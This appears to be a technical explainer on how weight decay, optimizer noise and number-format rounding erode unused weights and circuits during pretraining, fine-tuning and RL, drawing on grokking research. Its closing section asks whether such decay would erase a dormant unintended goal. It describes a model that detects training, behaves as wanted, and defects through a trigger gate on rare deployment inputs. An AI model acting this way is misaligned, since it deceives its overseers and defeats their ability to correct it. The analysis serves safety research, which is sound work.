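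It isn't yet clear whether such methods will replace weight decay. *Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled* (2026) reports that training with fixed weight norms eventually beat weight decay under a cosine schedule, but ended with a substantially higher loss under a schedule with a long plateau.

### When near-zero embedding rows come back into use

Normalization stops compensating for lost size in the input rows that decayed to almost nothing during pretraining. RMSNorm rescales each row to a standard size, so the first layer receives nearly the same vector however far the row has shrunk, as long as the row's root mean square stays well above √ε. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the root mean square of a row of 2,048 entries falls to √ε = 0.001 when the row's norm is about 0.045, a twentieth of its typical starting norm of 0.9. When a row is much smaller than that, RMSNorm divides it by roughly 0.001 whatever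 its size, so the output shrinks along with the row.

The constant ε also affects the gradient. If the layer divides by 0.001, backpropagation through it multiplies the gradient by 1,000. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the factor is 316. One such layer would do little harm, but Liu and colleagues, who surveyed these rows, show that the factors can compound across layers in gated models such as Mamba.

A typical gated layer summarizes the earlier tokens and multiplies this summary by a gate computed from the current token. If the current token's vector is almost zero, the gate is almost zero too, so the layer adds almost nothing to the residual stream. The next layer's input is then also below the floor, and the gradient is multiplied by another large factor. In Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, one token's vector had a norm of 6.6 × 10⁻³⁶ at the network's input and only 0.0085 after seven Mamba layers. The largest entry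 of the gradient on its embedding was 2 × 10³⁵.

Liu and colleagues confirmed the mechanism by setting the first layer's gate to the value it would have for the word "the", while leaving the backward calculation unchanged. The largest gradient entry dropped from 2 × 10³⁵ to 6.7.

Ordinary transformers mostly avoid this problem because the softmax in attention gives positive weight to earlier tokens even when the query is zero. Those tokens' normal-sized values bring the residual stream back above the floor within one layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gradient on a mid-sequence token stayed between 56 and 98 as Liu and colleagues shrank its embedding toward zero. The first position in a sequence has no earlier tokens to read, so the gradient there grows in inverse proportion to the embedding's norm unless a start-of-text token fills that position.

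The overflow bug described earlier erases this large gradient, which should otherwise at least revive the row, along with every other gradient in the batch. All 29 near-zero rows that came up in a 300-step run of Nemotron-3-Nano-4B were still at 6.6 × 10⁻³⁶ when it ended. Liu and colleagues fixed this by clipping the embedding gradients separately, in 64-bit arithmetic. The first update then raised each row's norm to about 3.5 × 10⁻⁴, which was enough to prevent further overflows but far below the norm of roughly 1 for ordinary rows. After 300 steps, the median norm was still only 0.006.

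None of this restores what the row contained before it decayed. Scaling the row back up would restore it, but an optimizer step adds a new vector whose direction comes from the new gradient. Each entry of a Nemotron row is around 10⁻³⁷, and the first update adds around 10⁻⁵. A 32-bit float holds about seven significant digits, so rounding erases the old entry.

For tokens that never occurred in pretraining, this loses only random starting values. A token that the model learned early and then stopped seeing would lose its learned values in the same way once its row had shrunk far enough, and the model would have to relearn its meaning from the new data.

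## How much of this happens during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning?

After pretraining, developers train a model further in several shorter stages. Mid-training continues next-token prediction on selected text for a last stretch. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. The last stage is usually reinforcement learning (RL) on answers the model writes itself.

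The same mechanisms act on weights that receive no gradient in every stage of training. But the learning rate in RL is usually at least a hundred times lower than in pretraining, and the runs are far shorter. Cumulative decay S is proportional to both learning rate and run length, so it is nearly zero in RL.

### S from stage to stage

The pretraining row and the first mid-training row below use settings from *Olmo 3* (2025). The other rows come from *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which reran the later stages of a smaller model, OLMo 2 1B, with its developers' published recipe. The last column shows how far gradient noise alone would typically move a weight of 0.02, as a share of its value. This estimate starts from the random-walk distance η√T and adjusts for falling learning rates and weight decay.

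| Stage | Learning rate | λ | Updates | S | Idle weight keeps | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, Olmo 3 7B | 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 | 1.41 million | 23 | 10⁻¹⁰ of its size | 70% |
| Mid-training, Olmo 3 7B | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 0 | 0.1 | 47,700 | 0.49 | 61% | 99% |
| Mid-training, OLMo 2 1B | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 0 | 0.1 | 23,852 | 0.089 | 91.5% | 32% |
| SFT, OLMo 2 1B | 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 0 | 0 | 13,466 | 0 | 100% | 10% |
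| DPO, OLMo 2 1B | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 0 | 0 | 2,905 | 0 | 100% | 0.4% |
| RL, OLMo 2 1B (two rounds) | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.01 | 10,416 | 0.00005 | 99.995% | 0.3% |

(For Olmo 3, the calculation assumes λ = 0.1 and a plain cosine schedule, whereas the real schedule was a modified cosine. Both models exempt their embeddings from decay.)

Mid-training still has a sizable effect, because its learning rate is close to that of pretraining. Olmo 3 7B's training on longer texts adds another 0.12 to S. A weight that stopped receiving gradient at the end of pretraining would keep about 54% of its size after both stages.

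Decay almost stops during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, partly because developers lower both λ and the learning rate. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) uses λ = 0.1 in pretraining and 10⁻⁷ in fine-tuning. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) uses 0.1 in pretraining and 0.01 in both SFT and RL. Even if λ stayed at 0.1, a large SFT run would shrink the weights only slightly. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists an SFT run with 47.6 billion tokens, batches of a million tokens and a learning rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. With λ = 0.1, its 47,600 steps would add at most 0.12 to S.

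The OLMo 2 1B rerun also helps show how much of the forgetting weight decay can explain. Its mid-training data included documents that a control run never saw, and the difference in how well the two models predicted those documents measures the remaining effect of each exposure. For documents inserted in the first 4,000 updates, only 21% of the peak effect survived to the end of mid-training. In the moving-average picture of AdamW, decay removed at most 8.5% of the weight change from each exposure, so most of the forgetting must come from later gradients overwriting what the model had learned. After SFT, DPO and RL, the average effect of single exposures was still 89% of what it had been at the end of mid-training.

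### A typical RL run

If an RL run of 400 steps at η = 3 × 10⁻⁶ uses the pretraining value of λ = 0.1, then ηλ is 3 × 10⁻⁷ and S is 400 × 3 × 10⁻⁷ = 0.00012, so an idle weight shrinks by 0.012%. A weight of 0.02 ends at 0.0199976. The half-life is about 2.3 million steps at these settings and about 6.9 million at η = 10⁻⁶.

In 400 steps, noise typically moves the weight by 3 × 10⁻⁶ × √400 = 6 × 10⁻⁵, which is 0.3% of 0.02 and 25 times as far as decay moves it. Moving it by the full 0.02 this way would take 44 million steps, or 400 million at η = 10⁻⁶, compared with 4,400 in the earlier pretraining example.

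Leftover momentum also moves a weight further than decay does over a run this short. With β = (0.9, 0.999) and m/√v = 0.2, the weight moves about 5 × 10⁻⁶ after its gradient stops, roughly twice as far as decay moves it in the whole run.

The change from noise grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so the change from decay eventually matches it. For a weight of 0.02, this takes about 250,000 steps at λ = 0.1 and 25 million at λ = 0.01, whatever the learning rate.

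### What rounding hides

These changes are so small that the number format can determine whether they register at all. Most large models compute in BF16, a 16-bit format with only 128 values between 1 and 2. The gaps between values scale with the number, so near 0.02 they are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. Since computers round to the nearest value, a change registers only if it exceeds half a gap. Half a gap is between 1/512 and 1/256 of the weight, or 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ for a weight of 0.02. A full-sized Adam step at η = 3 × 10⁻⁶ is about a twentieth of that.

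If the optimizer updated BF16 weights directly, rounding would erase nearly all such steps. With FP32 (32-bit) master weights, the gaps between representable values are 65,536 times smaller, so small steps add up. The BF16 copy that the network computes with changes to the next value only when the master weight crosses the midpoint between two BF16 values. For a weight of 0.02, that takes about 20 full-sized steps in the same direction.

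Decay also has to move a master weight past that midpoint before it can affect the network. When RL starts from a checkpoint saved in BF16, every master weight begins exactly on a BF16 value. At η = 3 × 10⁻⁶ and λ = 0.1, an idle weight of 0.02 would then decay for about 10,000 steps before the network used a different BF16 value for it. Until then, an idle circuit made of such weights would behave exactly as it did before RL.

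### When decay rounds to nothing

Rounding can also eliminate weight decay in the FP32 master weights. Just below 1, FP32 numbers are 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the factor 1 − ηλ rounds to exactly 1 whenever ηλ is below about 3.0 × 10⁻⁸. With η = 10⁻⁶ and λ = 0.01, ηλ is 10⁻⁸, and AdamW multiplies every weight by 1. Both *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* and *CoRe-Code* (2026) use these values for RL. An idle weight then has no half-life, because decay never shrinks it. The RL settings in the OLMo 2 recipe give an even smaller ηλ of 5 × 10⁻⁹, so the correct value of S is zero, not the 0.00005 in the table.

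The exact rounding depends on the code. PyTorch's standard AdamW computes 1 − ηλ in 64-bit arithmetic but converts it to FP32 to multiply the weights, so the limit of 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ applies. PyTorch's "fused" version, a faster GPU routine, subtracts ηλθ from θ instead. An idle weight then stays fixed if the magnitude of ηλθ is less than half the gap to the next FP32 number, so the limit is between 3 × 10⁻⁸ and 6 × 10⁻⁸, depending on the weight.

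NVIDIA's Apex library adds the decay term to the gradient step and subtracts the sum from the weight. With a learning rate of η = 10⁻⁶ and weight decay of λ = 0.01, a weight that receives no gradient still doesn't move. A weight that also gets a gradient step can decay slightly on average, because the decay term sometimes changes how the combined step is rounded.

*Every Step Evolves* (2025) reports RL settings close to this limit for a trillion-parameter model, with λ = 0.01 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ in one stage and 3 × 10⁻⁶ in the next. PyTorch's standard code would apply no decay in the first stage. In the second, ηλ is 3.00 × 10⁻⁸, just above the limit of 2.98 × 10⁻⁸, so the decay factor rounds down to the next FP32 number below 1. Idle weights would then halve every 8.4 million steps instead of the intended 23 million. With the fused code, nearly all idle weights would stay fixed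 in both stages. These differences are negligible over a few thousand steps, but extrapolating from the nominal λ to a very long RL run can be badly wrong.

### How many weights does RL change?

Miahi and Belilovsky, in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured how often RL changes the weights that the network computes with. They trained five models (three from the Qwen2.5 family, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B) for 400 steps at η = 3 × 10⁻⁶. On average, a step left the BF16 values of about 99% of the weights unchanged, although nearly all the weights had a nonzero gradient. About 97% of the values were the same in checkpoints 32 steps apart.

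This result is expected from the rounding threshold. A step of size η immediately changes a stored weight only if the weight is smaller than roughly 256η, or 7.7 × 10⁻⁴, and about 95% to 98% of the weights in these models are larger than that. Miahi and Belilovsky set λ to zero, so their runs have no weight decay.

Over a whole run, many more weights change. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models from before and after RL, counting DPO and similar methods as RL. RL had changed 5% to 30% of the weights, whereas supervised fine-tuning had changed 85% to 94%. They describe about 72% of the weights in one run as never updated. When they retrained two models and updated only the weights that had changed in the original run, they got almost the same final weights.

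In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their RL training in FP32. The models performed identically, but no weights stayed unchanged, so in their setting BF16 had hidden the updates. Weights that look unchanged after RL in BF16 are therefore weak evidence that RL leaves most of a network alone, or that an idle circuit there is safe from noise as well as decay.

The measured share of changed weights also depends on how large a difference must be to count as a change. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored differences of up to 10⁻⁵, which is more than the gap between adjacent BF16 values for weights below about 0.002. RL changes small weights most easily, so this tolerance misses many changes. When they lowered it to 10⁻⁸, the share of weights counted as changed in one model rose from 19% to 48%.

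In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a test equivalent to comparing every bit and found that RL had changed between 8% and 64% of the weights. The shares were highest in two models trained from the same base, at least one of them for more than 3,000 steps. With a higher learning rate, most of the unchanged weights changed too.

A random walk gives figures in the same range. If every weight starts on a BF16 value and receives only noise, 400 steps at η = 3 × 10⁻⁶ would change the BF16 value of about 31% of weights near 0.02 and 61% of weights near 0.01. Many weights can therefore be unchanged in BF16 even if every weight moves at every step. This doesn't show that RL updates are mostly noise, since the released models had various learning rates and run lengths.

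Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding can't fully explain this, because common RL software already keeps the optimizer's running averages in FP32. They compared five RL runs that started from the same model but used different data and methods. In one layer, the sets of changed weights overlapped by about 0.58 on a scale where 1 means identical sets, against about 0.43 expected by chance. Some of this overlap could arise because the same small weights cross the rounding threshold most easily in every run. But the changes also formed stripes along particular rows and columns, which suggests that RL makes larger updates to some parts of a matrix than to others.

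Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that the number of weights that change depends on the training data. SFT on the model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on data unlike the model's own output left only about 7% unchanged. They relied partly on released models, so these comparisons don't separate the effect of the data from the effects of other settings.

Much of the movement in RL also depends on Adam's rescaling of tiny gradients. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) reports that plain SGD matches or outperforms AdamW in RL while changing fewer than 0.02% of the weights, over 1,000 times fewer than AdamW. If developers switched to SGD for RL, nearly idle weights would probably move far less.

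### Stronger decay in pretraining makes fine-tuning more effective

Weight decay during pretraining can also affect fine-tuning by changing the weights that fine-tuning starts from. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models of up to 4 billion parameters with different values of λ, then fine-tuned each model on the same tasks. Models pretrained with λ above the usual 0.1 generally learned the tasks better, up to a point.

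Among the weight decay values tested, λ = 1.0 gave the best results on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning in all four groups of models pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter. For models pretrained on 140 tokens per parameter, which is closer to current practice, the best value was 0.3. The value that gave the lowest pretraining loss was usually smaller, and was 0.1 for the 140-token models.

Han and colleagues found that stronger decay made the models' internal representations easier to separate with a linear classifier, constrained the attention matrices and reduced overfitting. Smaller weights may also be a cause, though their results don't establish this. At the noise equilibrium, raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 would shrink weights by a factor of about 3.2, making them proportionally more sensitive to a fine-tuning step of the same length.

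A higher λ in pretraining would therefore shrink an idle circuit faster before fine-tuning, and might also make the weights around it change more during fine-tuning. But the experiments measured how well models learned new tasks, so they don't show whether old, unused abilities were also easier to remove.

### What would change the estimate

Longer RL runs alone would change little at current learning rates. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, one of the longer runs in Mukherjee and colleagues' comparison, had about 8,000 steps. If a run of 100,000 updates used η = 3 × 10⁻⁶ and λ = 0.1, decay would remove 3% of an idle weight and noise would move a weight of 0.02 by about 5%. A million updates would raise these figures to 26% and roughly 13%. These estimates depend on the number of updates, and RL software often makes several per reported step. For example, *WildTrace* (2026) describes an RL run of 450 steps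 with four minibatches each, or 1,800 updates if the optimizer steps once per minibatch.

Higher learning rates would have a larger effect, but they often make RL on language models unstable. Miahi and Belilovsky found that this happened above about 5 × 10⁻⁶. They also estimate that in FP8, an 8-bit format, a change must reach about 1/16 of a weight's size to register, so lower precision would hide even more of the movement.

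Some RL uses higher learning rates. *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages* (2026) trains models that produce text by gradually filling in a masked passage. It uses η = 3 × 10⁻⁵ and a weight decay of 0.1 for 4,000 to 10,000 steps. If the decay is decoupled, the longest run has an S of 0.03, about 250 times that of the 400-step example, but an idle weight still keeps 97% of its size.

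However, the paper calls its optimizer Adam, and whether it used Adam or AdamW would matter more here than the length of the run. Under Adam with an L2 penalty, an idle weight of 0.02 would reach zero in about 670 steps once its old gradients had faded.

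## How much does a circuit weaken when its weights drift?

Most circuits compute in several steps, with each weight matrix acting on the output of the one before. If decay shrinks every weight in a circuit to e^(−S) of its size, each matrix weakens the signal by that factor, and the factors multiply. After passing through n decaying matrices, the signal has about

e^(−nS)

of its original strength. At S = 1, each matrix keeps 37% of its size, but three in a row pass on only 5% of the signal. The rule is exact for a network of ReLU layers without biases. As Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, point out, multiplying all the weights of such a network by c multiplies its output by c^κ, where κ is the number of layers.

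| S | One matrix | Two | Three | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 82% | 74% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 37% | 22% | 5% |
| 1 | 37% | 14% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 14% | 1.8% | 0.2% | 0.0006% |

An idle weight accumulates an S of about 0.5 in Olmo 3's main mid-training stage, and about 1.8 in the last quarter of OLMoE's cosine schedule. In the earlier example of a 400-step RL run, S was 0.00012, so even a signal that passes through six idle matrices in a row would weaken by less than 0.1%.

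An ordinary feed-forward block applies two matrices in sequence, so n is 2. The gated blocks common in recent language models multiply the outputs of two matrices and feed the product to a third, so n is 3. If one gated block detects a trigger and another acts on it, n is 6. Residual connections let a signal skip layers, so a single circuit can have paths of different lengths. At S = 1, a path through two matrices keeps 14% of its strength and a path through four keeps 1.8%. If the circuit's output depends on the balance between these paths, drift changes the output as well as weakening it.

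Gradient noise adds a random part to each matrix. If the circuit is linear and the noise in each matrix is independent, the original signal still shrinks by a factor of e^(−nS) on average, but the noise also adds random output that makes the signal harder for later layers to detect.

### Where the rule fails

*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) lists biases, normalization, residual paths of mixed length and attention as features that generally break this scaling. These features can make a circuit fade faster or more slowly than the rule predicts.

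Biases matter because training recipes usually exempt them from decay. Suppose a ReLU unit has a bias of −1 and the trigger produces a weighted input of 3, so the unit's output is 2. At S = 0.5 the weighted input is 1.82 and the output is 0.82, which is 41% of the original instead of the 61% it would be if the bias decayed too. At S = 1.1 the weighted input falls to 1 and the unit stops firing. It then gets no gradient even when the trigger returns, so training can't easily restore it.

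A positive bias can do the opposite. If a unit has a bias of +1 and ordinary inputs contribute −3, it is silent on those inputs. Decay shrinks the −3 toward zero while the bias stays at +1, so at S = 1.1 the unit starts to fire on ordinary inputs. The loss then depends on the unit, so it is no longer idle.

Attention can fade much faster than e^(−nS). A head scores each earlier token by comparing a query with a key, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. If the query and key matrices both decay, the scores shrink by a factor of e^(−2S). Suppose a trigger token scores 8 and 1,000 other tokens score 0, which gives the trigger 75% of the attention. At S = 0.5, its score falls to 2.9 and its share to 1.9%. The value and output matrices also decay, so the trigger's effect on the head's output falls to 0.9% of what it was, whereas e^(−nS) with n = 4 gives 14%. A trigger that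 started with a score of 30 would still score 11 and keep 98% of the attention. With QK-Norm, the pattern of attention wouldn't change.

Normalization between the matrices slows the fading. If a chain of three matrices has a normalization layer after each of the first two, and those layers normalize only the chain's own output, then only the last matrix's shrinkage weakens the signal. At S = 1, 37% of the signal remains instead of 5%. In a transformer, the idle circuit usually supplies only a small share of the residual stream, so normalization restores little of its signal.

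The model's preferred token changes only once the circuit has weakened past a threshold. Suppose a two-matrix circuit adds 10 to the score of one token, which would otherwise trail its only serious rival by 4. The token's probability is 99.8% at S = 0, 94% at S = 0.2, 50% at S = 0.46, and 7% at S = 1. Tests that check only the model's preferred answer would show no change until S reached 0.46. Pracher and colleagues use the same reasoning in reverse to explain how a smoothly growing circuit can cause a sudden jump in accuracy.

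### When active tasks use the same weights

So far, we have assumed that every weight in the circuit is idle. In practice, active tasks may use many of the same weights, and then parts of a matrix can shrink while others keep their size.

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) gives an example small enough to follow by hand. A model with two weights computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example is the input (1, 1) with the answer 2. The weights start at (−1, 1). Both get the same gradient, so the loss changes only their sum, and within about ten steps they reach roughly (0, 2), which fits the example. After that, the loss keeps the sum near 2, and only weight decay changes the difference w₁ − w₂. The next table shows the weights from that point, ignoring the small effect of decay on the sum.

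| | w₁ | w₂ | Response to (1, 1) | Response to (1, −1) | Response to (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After fitting | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| At S = 1 | 0.63 | 1.37 | 2 | −0.74 | 0.63 |
| After long decay | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Neither weight is idle, and decay makes w₁ grow. The model's response to (1, −1) fades because that input is perpendicular to the training example. The input (1, 0) overlaps with the training example, so the model's response to it changes to a new value instead of fading.

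The same split applies to any linear layer. Let P be the projection onto the span of the training inputs. Then the weight matrix W equals WP + W(I − P). The first term acts on directions seen in training, and the second acts only on unseen directions. Under SGD, gradients change only WP, so they can replace what decay removes from it. Decay multiplies W(I − P) by e^(−S), as it does an idle weight.

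Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, proved this for linear models and checked it in one with 60 weights and eight training examples. With ηλ = 10⁻⁴ and decoupled decay, the unseen part shrank by a measured 1.00005 × 10⁻⁴ per step. Kim also rescaled the part that affects only new inputs by factors from 0.03 to 30, and every training prediction stayed the same to within rounding error. With an L2 penalty and momentum of 0.95, the unseen part shrank about 21 times as fast, because momentum accumulated the penalty as well as the gradients. (Kim's version of momentum leaves out the factor 1 − β.)

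If an idle circuit's trigger overlaps with active inputs, the circuit's response is the sum of a part from seen directions and a part from unseen ones. The next table shows three circuits whose responses start at 1, assuming active tasks hold the seen part fixed.

| Seen part | Unseen part | Response at S = 1 | After long decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.7 |
| 2 | −1 | 1.63 | 2 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.26 | −1 |

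Sharing preserves most of the first circuit, strengthens the second and reverses the third. The seen part stays fixed only while the active tasks' requirements for it stay the same. If new data changes those requirements, gradients can rewrite the seen part much faster than decay removes the unseen part. Adam can also change the unseen part, because its updates can have components outside the span of the training inputs.

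In nonlinear networks, the weight directions that affect the training outputs change during training. Kim trained a network with 6,528 weights to add numbers modulo 17 and found, at step 2,000, that small changes along 3,842 directions had no effect on its training outputs. Part of the weights' component along those directions did affect outputs on new inputs, and that part then shrank several times more slowly than the linear theory predicts. Kim attributes this to the network learning new features, which changed which directions affected the training outputs. The experiment used only one network and one random seed, but it suggests that the linear theory can overstate how fast a shared circuit weakens.

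### How rarely can a circuit be used and still survive?

Gradients can also hold up a direction only partly, if the data rarely use it. For plain gradient descent with decay, let h be the curvature of the loss along one weight. The weight settles at a fraction

h/(h + λ)

of that best value. If only one example in a thousand uses the weight, h is a thousandth of its value on that example. With λ = 0.1, a weight keeps 91% of its best value at h = 1, 50% at h = 0.1 and 9% at h = 0.01. Pracher and colleagues prove a similar result for bias-free ReLU networks whose outputs respond to weight changes in a fixed way. Decay leaves the largest share of error in the directions to which the current features respond most weakly.

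The cutoff is sharper when two weights act in sequence. Suppose a circuit's strength is the product of two equal weights, the best strength is 1, and h is the curvature along this product. Setting the gradient to zero gives a strength of 1 − λ/h. At λ = 0.1, the circuit keeps 50% of its strength if h = 0.2 and none if h is 0.1 or less. A single weight would still keep half its size at h = 0.1. *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) discusses the general case, in which decay on a product x of K weights acts like a penalty on |x|^(2/K) and favors solutions with many exact zeros.

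AdamW is much kinder to rarely used weights. As calculated earlier, one gradient of almost any size after a long idle spell moves a weight by 5.84η in total at β2 = 0.95, and by 31.8η at β2 = 0.999. If uses are N steps apart, decay removes about ηλ|w|N between them. The two balance when

N = 5.84/(λ|w|) at β2 = 0.95, or 31.8/(λ|w|) at β2 = 0.999

The learning rate cancels out. For |w| = 0.02 and λ = 0.1, the break-even interval is about 2,900 steps in the first case and 15,900 in the second. With batches of four million tokens, that is one use every 12 billion tokens in the first case and every 64 billion in the second.

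If a circuit is used less often than this, its weights settle at a smaller size but don't disappear. The next table gives the largest weight that such gradients can maintain, measured just before each use, at η = 3 × 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1.

| Steps between uses | β2 = 0.95 | β2 = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.019 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.0050 | 0.027 |
| 30,000 | 0.0012 | 0.0065 |
| 100,000 | 0.00009 | 0.0005 |

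These figures are optimistic, mainly because they assume every gradient points toward restoring the weight. If a quarter of the gradients point the other way, both the net movement and the break-even interval halve. If the circuit increases the loss on the training data, each use pushes the weight toward zero instead. At β2 = 0.95, about a dozen isolated gradients would then reduce a weight of 0.02 to zero.

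The calculation also assumes that the gradient is exactly zero between uses, but in most of a transformer, gradient noise keeps v from fading. A useful gradient about as large as the usual noise then moves the weight by only about η in total, which shortens the break-even interval to 500 steps.

Very small gradients shorten the interval further. With ε = 10⁻⁸, the averaged gradient of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ from the earlier example moves the weight by only about 0.24η, which reduces the interval to roughly 120 steps.

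A shrunken circuit is also harder to restore. In a product of weights, the gradient on each weight is proportional to the product of the others. If three matrices have each fallen to 10% of their size, the gradient on each one is about 1% of what it was. Xu and colleagues give an example in which plain gradient descent never gets past zero for this reason, while steps that cancel this shrinkage reach the correct answer. AdamW should behave more like the second method until the gradient approaches ε.

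### Grokking

The best-documented removal of a circuit comes from research on grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples quickly but learns to handle new ones only much later. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied grokking in a one-layer transformer without LayerNorm that learned to add two numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs, using AdamW with η = 0.001 and λ = 1. Each step used the whole training set.

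The network learned a general method for addition that represents numbers as rotations at five key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues tracked this circuit separately from the memorized answers by deleting the key frequencies from the model's output or keeping only them. They divided the training run into three phases.

| Phase | Steps | Length in units of 1/(ηλ) |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | 1.4 |
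| Formation of the general circuit | 1,400 to 9,400 | 8.0 |
| Cleanup of the memorized answers | 9,400 to 14,000 | 4.6 |

With 1/(ηλ) equal to 1,000 steps, an idle weight would shrink to 1% of its size during cleanup, so the length of cleanup is consistent with removal by weight decay. But it isn't a reliable measure of the decay rate, because the memorized answers had started to weaken before cleanup began. The model's training loss with the key frequencies deleted rose throughout the second phase and leveled off during cleanup.

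The second phase shows how strongly gradients can protect a circuit. If the memorizing circuit had received no gradient during those 8,000 steps, its weights would have shrunk to 0.03% of their size. Yet at the end of the phase, it still spoiled the model's answers on new pairs. It probably lasted because it still helped fit the training data, so gradients replaced part of what decay removed.

Cleanup was also incomplete. In the final model, deleting everything except the key frequencies reduced the loss by another 70%, though the loss was already tiny.

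In Nanda and colleagues' experiment, ηλ was about 33 times as large as in the pretraining example, where η = 3 × 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1. If the length of cleanup scales with 1/(ηλ), the same cleanup would take about 150,000 steps in the pretraining example and 15 million at the settings of the 400-step RL run.

Several groups have tested whether grokking follows this timescale. *Omnigrok* (2022) predicted that the time to generalize is proportional to 1/λ, and reported that models in Nanda and colleagues' setup spent longer overfitting when decay was weaker. Pracher and colleagues trained 1,890 small transformers with different learning rates and decay strengths. Among those that grokked, the time to reach 80% accuracy on new examples scaled with 1/(ηλ). This supports the timescale but doesn't identify what changes inside the network, since linear models with fixed features can show the same scaling.

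In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) recorded the total weight norm at which small networks normally grokked, then rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of that value. The networks still grokked, but each extra 10% of norm roughly doubled the time it took. One circuit can therefore replace another without the total norm falling. The rescaling applies to all the weights together, so weights that the loss doesn't support can still shrink relative to the rest. Adding LayerNorm altered the effect, as expected if normalization separates the size of the weights from what the network computes.

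### Why a circuit in use can still lose out

In grokking, decay removes a memorizing circuit even though it gives correct answers on all the training data. Varma and colleagues explain this by efficiency, meaning how large an output score a circuit produces for a given weight norm. Larger scores for correct answers lower the loss, and decay penalizes larger weights, so training shifts weight from the less efficient circuit to the more efficient one. A memorizing circuit needs more weight for every added example and a generalizing circuit doesn't, so the generalizing circuit is more efficient above some critical number of examples.

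"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" predicts that grokking can reverse, which it calls ungrokking. In its experiments, one-layer transformers were trained on the full set of additions until they were perfect, then trained further on a small subset of the same examples. When the subset was below a critical size, accuracy on the removed examples fell from perfect to near zero. The general circuit still answered every remaining example correctly, but memorizing those few examples required smaller weights. The final accuracy didn't depend on the strength of weight decay, which fits the idea that this strength affects how fast a circuit disappears more than whether it does.

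So a circuit that is in use may not survive if a more efficient circuit can do the same job on the current data. It is unclear how often this happens in language models. Varma and colleagues note that realistic tasks involve many circuits with a wide range of efficiencies. They acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete, because grokking sometimes happens without weight decay.

More recent theory describes the same pressure in general terms. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove that when weight decay λ is very small, the weights first move to a set of solutions where the loss has no gradient, as they would without decay. After a time of about 1/λ, they begin to drift along that set toward smaller norms. Musat derived a similar result for networks with zero training loss and tested it in small networks learning modular addition. The updates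 matched the predicted direction best during grokking.

An idle circuit's weights simply decay, but weights shared with active tasks move toward the arrangement that performs those tasks with the least total weight. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) notes that linear regression with weak decay ends at the solution that training without decay would reach from weights of zero. In that setting, decay eventually erases everything in the starting weights that the data don't support.

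These proofs assume smooth gradient descent on the full dataset, not AdamW on noisy batches. Language models also never reach zero loss during pretraining, so new gradients keep moving their weights while decay acts. The proofs are therefore a better guide to which solutions decay favors than to how quickly a large model would reach them.

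## Would these forces wear away a dormant goal?

A model might have a goal that its developers did not intend and that nothing in training brings out. *Training Trace Priors*, a post on an online forum for AI safety research, describes a model that can somehow detect that it is in training and acts as its developers want until training ends. Later, a rare or unfamiliar input leads it to pursue the unintended goal. The post argues that such a model needs machinery that determines when and how to defect, and that this machinery can't be active in training, because defecting there would raise the loss. *Training Trace Priors and Speed Priors* gives the simplest version, a logic gate that outputs False throughout training and True in deployment.

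One reply is that weight decay would remove this machinery. The arithmetic of idle weights supports that reply only if five things are true:

1. The loss on the training data doesn't depend on the goal's weights, so no useful gradient maintains them.
2. Those weights are separate from the ones that active tasks use.
3. The training recipe applies decay to them.
4. Enough training remains after the goal has formed.
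5. Shrinking the weights destroys what they compute.

As covered earlier, training recipes apply weight decay to nearly all matrices, and a goal that forms early in pretraining goes through far more decay than one that forms in RL. A circuit also usually fades faster than its weights do. The forum debate is mostly about whether a dormant goal would be stored in separate weights that get no gradient.

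### "Use it or lose it"

In the comments on *Training Trace Priors*, one participant suggested weight decay as at least a partial solution, calling it a "use it or lose it" approach. Weights that don't contribute to the loss receive no gradient to counteract the decay, so it pushes them toward zero. The participant thought this was simpler, and perhaps more robust, than the post's proposal to record each gate's outputs during training and penalize the network for gates whose outputs rarely change.

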